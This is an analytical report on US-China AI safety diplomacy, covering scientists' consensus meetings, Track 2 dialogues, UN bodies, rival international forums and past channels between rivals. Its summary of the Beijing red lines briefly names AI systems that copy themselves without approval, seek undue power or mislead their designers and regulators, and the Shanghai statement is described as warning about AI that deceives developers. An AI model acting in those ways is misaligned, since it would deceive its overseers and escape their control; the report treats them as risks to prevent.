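The scientists' meetings began in October 2023. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the first one with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, convened it. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted every meeting since. The forum takes no money from AI companies. Its staff include Saad Siddiqui, who led the comparison of Chinese and American documents on AI risk.

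The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth. The organisers say the first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, but Noema places it at Bletchley Park, where Britain held its AI summit that week.

| Meeting | Safe AI Forum's partners | Some of the signatories | Main message |
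|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | (FAR.AI and partners ran this meeting) | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Max Tegmark | Governments should coordinate on safety research and rules |
| Beijing, March 10–11, 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), ByteDance's head of research | AI developers should not cross five red lines |
| Venice, September 5–8, 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Singaporean official Ong Chen Hui | AI safety is a "global public good" |
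| Shanghai, July 22–25, 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hinton, Yao, Dan Hendrycks, Wei Kai of a state-linked institute | Developers should guard against AI that deceives them |
| London, April 17–19, 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Countries should jointly prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a good example of what the scientists sign. It proposes these limits:

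- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
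- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Several of these lines concern what a system *can* do, so under the statement developers would have to show that a capability is absent, through thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Governments would register large models and training runs, and countries whose rules fell short of a global standard could lose access to foreign markets. The scientists also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

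Words such as "unduly" and "serious" would need definitions before anyone could enforce the lines. Developers may already have crossed one of them. The London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), reports that frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The Venice meeting came closest to proposing a safe zone. According to the organisers' summary, its statement suggests that states "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area" of academic and technical work. The statement itself, which Noema reprints, calls for an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and for developers to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm. The London meeting moved on to misuse by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, and gave the United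 States and China "a particular responsibility" for coordination. Such misuse is much closer to what the two governments say they want to discuss than a limit on what their companies may build.

### Concordia AI, Singapore and China's safety network

Other organisations connect the same people between meetings. Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, has written studies with the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on how scientists should assess AI risks internationally and on AI safety as a global public good. Its founder, Brian Tse, was once affiliated with an Oxford research centre on AI governance. Concordia AI also hosts a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At one session, Dawn Song of Berkeley explained how easily attackers can defeat existing safety methods, then held a discussion with researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory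 and Peking University. The conference has strong official backing. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

Singapore's government brought together a larger group in April 2025, during the trade war. More than 100 researchers, officials and business leaders from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, officials from the country's digital agency write in *Strengthening global AI safety*, and 88 people signed it. The consensus set out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The organisers wanted topics that experts everywhere would consider valuable, so the document avoids the question of who should regulate whom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updated it in July 2026.

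In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, China's AI safety researchers gained a shared body for dealing with foreign institutions. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay by Yaqi Li in China Focus (2026), describes how researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched this body, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Carnegie researchers call it a "loose coalition". It gives foreign AI safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it lacks the authority of a government agency. In March 2026, people from the Safe AI Forum visited Fudan University to compare Chinese and American rules for frontier AI, and Tsinghua to discuss technical safety.

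### Which explanations for their survival fit the evidence?

Li says the unofficial dialogues lasted because they had private money, didn't need official approval, dealt with risks that both countries share, and drew on personal ties among researchers. He contrasts them with climate cooperation, which relied on presidents and shrank when Trump withdrew his support in his first term. Participants add that keeping a low profile helped. These explanations are hard to separate because the two main dialogues shared most of these advantages.

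Low publicity is the easiest factor to test because the dialogues handled it in opposite ways. Meserole says that staying out of public view took pressure off the Brookings-Tsinghua teams and helped them build trust. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly in Track 2 meetings because they don't have to reach a public consensus. But the scientists have published a consensus under their names every time and are still meeting, so a dialogue can evidently survive without a low profile, even if keeping one may improve the conversations.

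It is less clear whether private money helped dialogues continue. Private donors paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, but the Singapore Consensus, which a government hosted, also survived the trade war. Perhaps having funding that neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off matters more than having private funding.

The American side depended less on official approval than the Chinese side did. Tsinghua is a state university, and when the scientists met in Beijing and Shanghai, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, which they could hardly have done without at least tacit consent. Xiao said in the webinar that academics should go ahead and prepare because the governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly, which sounds more like official permission than independence.

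Direct official involvement seems to make talks more fragile. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hold a Track 1.5 dialogue that officials attend. They held it in June 2024 and not again until August 2026, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). During those 26 months, the Brookings-Tsinghua teams held at least three rounds and the scientists met three times. But this is only one comparison, and the Track 1.5 talks cover the whole US-China relationship, so some other dispute may have caused the gap.

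Officials may also leave private talks alone because stopping them would achieve little. Cancelling a meeting of professors would be a much weaker protest than China's suspension of military talks in 2022, and it would cut off a source of information when few others were open. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, told KPBS that after that suspension the Americans used Track 2 meetings to suggest ideas for restarting the military talks.

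Shared technical questions cannot be enough to sustain a dialogue, because the officials in Geneva faced the same questions and never met again. Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Xiao lists agreed objectives among the main lessons of her own dialogue. Her dialogue could also fall back on the dull task of defining terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined through the glossary group in 2023, recalls that discussions about terminology still gave the teams common ground as substantive US-China dialogue grew harder.

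Personal ties probably helped too, though it is hard to say how much. Meserole credits dinners and side conversations, and thinks the teams coped with the pandemic because they had already met in person. All four conveners of the first scientists' meeting signed the London statement two and a half years later. But people who keep meeting also become friends, so these ties exist partly because the dialogues continued. A better test is whether a dialogue continues after its founders leave. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have added members and changed some roles, while the scientists' dialogue still depends on a few famous people, several of them near the end of their careers.

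Organisers seldom announce that a dialogue has ended, so a study of dialogues that lasted may give too much credit to features that the failed ones also had. None of these features fully protected the talks from politics. Xiao said that new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold and that tension between the governments limited what her group achieved.

### What did the dialogues change?

Participants most often claim credit for the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. That April, Brookings reported that the two teams shared an understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima seven months later. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track 2 talks on military AI, told KPBS that years of quiet dialogue had made the agreement possible. Forrest, the funder, credits the glossary, which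 came out 11 weeks before the Lima meeting.

The order of events fits these claims, but the American half of the idea was government policy before the experts wrote it down. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop". Kahl was its head of policy at the time. The American team therefore brought an official position into the talks. If the dialogue changed anything, it was probably on the Chinese side, where the commitment was new. The experts could have shown Beijing what Washington was ready to say, and reassured Washington that the subject was worth raising. That would matter, but the people who describe this contribution took part in such talks or funded them, and they do not cite a Chinese government document that drew on the dialogue's work.

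Beran's account of the military talks is better evidence that a Track 2 idea can reach a government, because she was on the government side. She says that her colleagues tested ideas for the level and topics of future meetings in private dialogues, then took them back to formal negotiations. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks. But the ideas came from officials, and the subject was not AI.

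The scientists' influence is harder to trace. Zhang has claimed that many governments, including China's, used the group's statements as a source for their policies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), says such statements have informed official negotiations. The organisers say Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. None of these accounts identifies a rule or a sentence that a government took from the scientists.

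Similar wording in Chinese official statements and the scientists' texts is weak evidence of influence, because Chinese officials have their own tradition of such language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including a call to ensure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments", which could have appeared in one of the scientists' texts. But China's ethical norms for AI already included the principle that AI should always remain under human control in 2021, two years before the scientists first met. Xi's use of that phrase at Shenzhen can therefore be explained without Track 2 dialogues.

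It is also unclear whether the dialogues led to the incident channel. The Venice statement recommended incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao called for ways to communicate about AI incidents shortly before the May 2026 summit. The governments agreed on a channel that September. But American officials could just as easily have taken the idea from the Cold War hotlines, so the dialogues can safely be credited only with keeping it under discussion.

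### Influence in Washington and independence in Beijing

Li, who supports these dialogues, acknowledges that they have little influence in Washington. The Americans who attend them and those who brief Congress on AI belong to largely separate networks. Foundations concerned with AI safety fund much of the attendees' work, while government contracts and donors close to the defence industry support those who brief Congress. Li complains that there is no channel for bringing the glossary to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes American technical standards.

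The glossary is a weaker example than he suggests. He calls it more precise than anything the US government has produced and mentions its definition of "frontier model". The American half has no entry for that term and takes many of its definitions from government publications, especially the Pentagon's. American officials would learn more from the Chinese half, which shows how a Chinese negotiator might understand the same words.

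R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, responds to the broader criticism with a more modest case for Track 2. He says Track 2 groups will never have more access than officials, but officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, and officials can disown any idea that fails. People like Kahl and Beran also help because they know what a government can use. But both worked for Biden, and their access presumably shrank when Trump returned to office.

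Another criticism is that foreign policy and military specialists dominated Track 2 talks on AI, with too few scientists and people from industry. Xu and Sun (2024) pointed this out in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, and Sun belongs to the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings. The scientists' meetings partly fill that gap, and their signatories have included staff of Anthropic, ByteDance and Z.ai. But company staff have their own interests, even at meetings that AI companies do not fund.

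Western participants worry instead that their Chinese colleagues may be repeating the government's position. China's safety research network includes two institutes with direct government ties, and two staff members from one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, were among the signatories in Shanghai. Li replies that Americans should treat the talks as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking, not as a concession. A scholar who reflects Beijing's views can tell Americans more about what Beijing would accept than a complete outsider could.

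That answer works less well for scientific claims. If a Chinese institute reports that a model is safe, its foreign partners need to know that nobody told it what to find. Li recommends that Chinese institutions publish their research methods and open their governance to outside review, so others can check the work without trusting the people who did it.

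## Can wider international forums keep both the US and China at the table?

American and Chinese officials also discuss AI in forums that include dozens of other countries. A wider forum might protect a safe zone better than two-party talks, because a government that walked out would offend its partners as well as its rival. But in every forum compared below, one of the two powers has refused to sign, voted no, stayed away or not joined.

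| Forum | Who belongs | What it produces | When either power held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Countries the host invites, including both powers | Non-binding declarations | China did not join the Seoul ministerial statement (2024); the US declined to sign in Paris (2025) |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | An annual report without policy advice | The US voted against appointing the members (2026) |
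| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | A summary by the co-chairs | The US missed the launch (2025) and sent only an adviser to the first session (2026) |
| APEC | 21 economies, including both powers and Taiwan | Non-binding statements | Trump skipped the leaders' meeting (2025) |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding statements and principles | The US boycotted the Johannesburg summit (2025) |
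| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US | Joint tests and technical guidance | China was not a founding member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, including China and Russia | A founding agreement | The US did not sign |

### The AI summits

Britain invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China and the United States both signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, China did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit declaration but the United States declined, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

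The American position had hardened by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* reports that he urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology instead.

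The host largely decides what a summit is about. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and frontier risks became less prominent over the series. A safe zone needs a list of issues that stays the same from one meeting to the next, so a summit that changes its theme with every host is a poor place to maintain one.

The summits' most lasting product is probably the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an off-the-record discussion held in July 2026. Participants said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, this shared vocabulary has spread further than any of the summits' declarations.

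### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on August 26, 2025. The United States did not force a vote then, but it expressed its opposition a month later. CSIS reports that Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at a Security Council debate on September 24, and that the United States was absent when the UN launched the Dialogue the next day.

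In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The UN's account of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, quotes the American representative calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic.

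The American vote did the panel little immediate harm, because its members review existing research and serve until February 2029. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel's preliminary report in July found that AI agents' capacity to handle software tasks is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Tanner and colleagues write that the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This gives governments little to reject, but leaves someone else to decide how to respond to the findings.

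The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, was partly meant to do that. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that they included more than 60 ministers. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about closing the gap between countries and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

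The written result is a summary by the two ambassadors who chaired the meeting, so no government had to sign it. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas where the chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit, and closing them will take sustained investment.
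- Developers and governments should protect human rights, and especially children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

The four do not include loss of control, cyber escalation or crisis communication. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the countries' statements, found very little in them about a forum to keep AI from threatening peace and security. The Dialogue also covers only civilian AI, so it could not take up the understandings about nuclear weapons and military decisions that American and Chinese leaders have discussed.

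The next session is due in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and the UN has named co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Dialogue's future after that is less certain. The UN describes it as a yearly event, but participants in the July discussion noted that the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that a new secretary-general could not abolish the Dialogue but might give it less priority.

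### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and tries to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no duty to test models or report incidents.

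The signing was still WAICO's main visible achievement in early December. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries the day after the signing, but he presented them as China's contribution, not as a WAICO programme. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and said the launch was more about optics than commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models. Five months is a short time for a new international organisation, though, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

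The United States is very unlikely to join WAICO. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies among its aims. It also has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Some participants in the July discussion feared that the two groupings together would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between blocs. Kazakhstan, however, has joined both, Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

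### APEC, the G20 and the safety institutes

APEC and the G20 have an advantage over newer forums because the United States and China already belong to both and have many other reasons to attend. Even so, Trump skipped the APEC leaders' meeting in South Korea in 2025, where Xi promoted WAICO, and the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg a few weeks later.

Trump attended APEC in Shenzhen in November 2026 but warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The G20 has come closer to a common text with the Carolina Principles, but these barely cover the two powers' obligations to each other when something goes wrong.

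The network of AI safety institutes does the most technical work of any of these forums. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine other founding members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Its members have run joint tests of AI models. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

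China's absence makes that work easier, because the members worry less about showing each other their methods. But it also leaves the people who test American models without regular official contact with their Chinese counterparts. China seems unlikely to become a full member, but Chinese institutes could join only the less sensitive discussions, such as whether tests are reliable.

### Why the two governments favour different forums

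Washington mainly objects to international bodies that could constrain American companies. CSIS notes that Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and welcomed similar ones from the G20, and that the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and led a UN resolution on AI. The second Trump administration sees global governance as an obstacle to innovation and to the spread of American values. It would rather set standards in practice by getting other countries to use American technology.

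Kratsios has also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A year later his government agreed to the incident channel, which is hard to reconcile with that remark unless the format matters as much as the subject. A two-party channel has no secretariat that could become a regulator, and nobody in it can outvote the United States.

Beijing's reasoning is almost the opposite. When the UN launched the Dialogue, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out principles that included equal rights for all countries in AI governance, the UN as the main channel, and resistance to "overstretching" the concept of national security, which is a complaint about export controls. In the Security Council, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu similarly condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American restrictions on technology. China also coordinates at the UN with the Group of 77, a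 bloc of more than 130 developing countries, so it can expect more support there than the United States can. CSIS concludes that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and gain soft power.

Supporting the Dialogue has been easy for China so far, because it has placed no demands on Chinese companies. China's opposition to blocs is also hard to reconcile with WAICO, although Beijing describes the organisation as open to all. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told China Daily (2026) that AI should not be "the exclusive preserve of major powers".

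*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives a fuller version of the argument for the UN. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Contributors came from several countries, but the writing group was Chinese. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that data, models and attacks cross borders so easily that no country can escape the risks or contain them with its own rules. They say separate national and regional systems leave gaps, so the world needs a common framework with the UN at its centre. They add that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate.

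To show urgency, the report cites a rise in AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the rise probably reflects greater press attention. A larger difficulty is that a risk can affect every country while only a few can reduce it. If 191 countries accepted a framework without the United States and China, it would not cover most frontier AI development.

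### What other countries want

Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about the dangers that dominate US-China talks. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! likewise found that universal access was the only theme that could unite the countries' statements. The countries disagreed about human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights.

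Treating access as a distraction from safety would be a mistake. Chatham House describes countries that depend on technology they neither make nor fully control and face an awkward choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Even US partners are nervous about losing access. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models.

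Other countries have a direct interest in what Washington and Beijing say to each other. Both governments might find it sensible to restrict powerful models to keep them away from terrorists. A hospital in Nairobi or a university in Jakarta could lose access as a result, though neither Kenya nor Indonesia would have taken part in the talks.

Some countries are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI systems. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative is developing models in local languages and charging for services in local currencies. Such projects give countries more choice about whose systems they use but will not give them a say in how the most capable models are tested.

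### Would a neutral host help?

Switzerland and Singapore are the most plausible third-country hosts. Geneva hosted the 2024 US-China talks and the first UN Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a Swiss AI summit there in 2027. Singapore belongs to the network of safety institutes and hosted the Singapore Consensus.

A neutral host is useful because it can issue the invitation. After a crisis, each government may want to talk but not want to be seen asking, and travelling to the other's capital can look like a concession. The host can also keep the documents and stay in touch with both sides between meetings. It could also share results that are not secret. Singapore could brief its Southeast Asian neighbours, and Switzerland could brief the UN bodies in Geneva, which would address some of the complaints from countries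 left out of the talks.

There is little evidence that location decides whether talks continue. The Geneva talks took place on neutral ground and never had a second round, while the talks that produced the incident channel took place in New York and Washington. Both governments wanted results in September 2026, and meeting in Switzerland could not have made them want results two years earlier. A neutral host would probably help most when both sides are willing to meet but embarrassed to say so.

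A host also has to stay acceptable to both the US and China. Chatham House thinks Britain could help align countries' AI rules, and lists among Britain's strengths its safety research, its contacts with both powers and its membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain group. That membership could easily count against Britain in Beijing.

### Breadth or depth?

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She said groups of countries should act first, as they have on climate change and human rights (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

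Two-party talks can go deeper mainly because participants can disclose more in them. No government would tell 163 delegations about an unrepaired flaw in its health system. But a private channel has few defenders if one leader loses interest, whereas the UN Dialogue went ahead despite American opposition. Wide membership therefore does more to keep a forum going than to keep the US and China in it, and a safe zone needs both countries to take part.

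Several proposals try to get around this by narrowing the subject. After the Geneva talks in 2024, Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argued that AI was too broad a subject, and the two governments' goals too different, for a single treaty. It recommended several targeted bargains. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, instead proposes a single global body limited to preventing catastrophes. She would leave human rights out of its founding agreement, because countries that disagree about values can still agree that they don't want an AI system to escape control.

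Bayer's body would get its power from a central register of the interfaces through which other software connects to advanced models. Companies would sign a contract to join, and those that broke the rules could lose their access keys. Her narrow agenda fits the idea of a safe zone well, but the enforcement plan has a major weakness because people can run open-weight models, including most of the leading Chinese ones, on their own computers without a registered interface. The US government would also see the register as the kind of centralised control that Kratsios rejects.

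Wider forums could more realistically work on technical standards. At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House says could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. GCSP reports that New York's law gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and suggests a similar period as an international norm. It also suggests a common list of critical incidents that would include stolen model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. Countries could adopt a common reporting format without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and the two powers could later use it in their own channel without joining a new organisation.

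Wider forums would still need some help from the two powers. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models or the reporting of AI risks to the financial system. One participant compared the UN's best role to that of an orchestra's conductor, but the UN cannot make either power take part.

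## What happened to earlier channels between rivals when relations broke down?

The US-China AI Dialogue is only a few months old and has not yet faced a serious crisis. Some older channels between rivals have, and their record is the best evidence on whether a safe zone can be protected from other disputes. In August 2022, China cut off its military and climate talks with the United States in a single announcement. Russia's invasion of Ukraine earlier that year had stopped the work of the Arctic Council, but Americans and Russians continued to run the International Space Station together.

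### Eight countermeasures over Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022. On August 5 China announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It cancelled military talks between regional commanders, between defence policy officials, and on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

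Most of the suspended talks had nothing to do with Taiwan. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas uses the term tactical linkage for cases where a government ties unrelated issues together to pressure the other side. He distinguishes this from substantive linkage, where the issues do affect each other. Climate talks were a convenient target because Washington valued them and suspending them did China no immediate harm. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, complained that the suspension punished the world rather than the United States.

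The climate talks resumed first. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to restart them, Kerry travelled to Beijing for formal talks in July 2023, and the two countries set up a climate working group that November. The military talks took longer, partly because the Chinese balloon of February 2023 ruined an early attempt to repair relations. Beijing also refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart while Li was under US sanctions. Xi removed Li in October 2023, and a month later he and Biden agreed in California to restore the military talks, 15 months after China had cut them off.

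The two countries' top generals spoke in December 2023, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. Defence policy officials met at the Pentagon on January 8 and 9, 2024, for their 17th round of talks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). Talks on safety at sea resumed in April, but the regional commanders did not speak until September, 25 months after the suspension. The channel was already weak before Pelosi's trip, since the previous round of defence policy talks was in September 2021.

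It is hard to say how much harm the suspension of talks did. The Air Force Safety Center cites a Pentagon count of more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the region between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade. But the count starts well before the suspension, which therefore cannot explain all of it. The dispute continued after the talks resumed. Arms Control Today's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* quotes a Chinese defence ministry statement, issued just after the Pentagon meeting, that urged Washington to take China's concerns seriously.

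Linkage also helped bring some cooperation back. At the California summit, China agreed to resume working with the United States on illegal drugs, and Washington lifted sanctions on a Chinese police laboratory. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), a study of European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, found that negotiators were considerably more likely to reach agreement when one side also offered a trade concession. A safe zone that ruled out all linkage would protect the talks from threats, but it would also prevent such bargains.

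One new channel between the United States and China failed even though relations had improved. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss nuclear weapons but did not continue the talks. China suspended them in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. These talks are probably the closest precedent for the 2024 AI meeting in Geneva, because officials met once on a sensitive subject and had no established routine for further meetings.

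### The Arctic Council stops meeting

Scholars of the Arctic long described the region as an exception to great-power rivalry, and the Arctic Council was their main example. The eight Arctic states founded it in 1996 to work on the environment and sustainable development, and gave Indigenous peoples' organisations a permanent place. Its founding declaration excludes military security. The council continued to work after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and its members signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 2017.

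Russia chaired the Arctic Council when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The other seven members stopped taking part in March, arguing that the invasion violated the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity on which the council rested, according to Radio Canada International's *Arctic Council resumes working group meetings, held virtually* (2024). The council's agenda already excluded military matters, but this did not keep the members at the table because they objected to meeting with Russia at all.

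The Belfer Center's *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* describes how the council partly recovered:

- In June 2022, the seven resumed projects without direct Russian participation, which were about 60 percent of the total.
- In May 2023, Norway took over the chair after discreet talks with Russia.
- In September 2023, Norway's new guidelines let experts from all eight countries work together in writing.
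- In 2024, the council's six working groups began to meet again, but only online.
- In May 2025, Denmark took over the chair, and the council approved plans for 41 projects.

Ministers and senior officials from the eight countries have still not held a formal council meeting since the invasion, almost five years ago. The online meetings are a poor substitute because experts are spread over so many time zones that any meeting longer than a few hours runs into the night for some of them, and the connection often fails in remote communities. Arctic Portal reports that the Danish chair has tried to work around these limits by holding small informal consultations among member states, Indigenous organisations and working groups.

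Vladislav Maslennikov, Russia's senior Arctic official, compared the Arctic Council to a car left in a garage until its parts rust, according to Vedomosti's *МИД описал позицию стран НАТО по работе в Арктическом совете с Россией* (2026). He blames the West for the freeze and says Moscow does not want to replace the council, according to *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Russia has an obvious interest in returning to normal without ending the war, but the Belfer Center also thinks the working groups should meet in person, because nobody can reliably track thawing permafrost or shrinking sea ice without Russian data. Western governments have resisted, fearing that closer contact would look like a concession.

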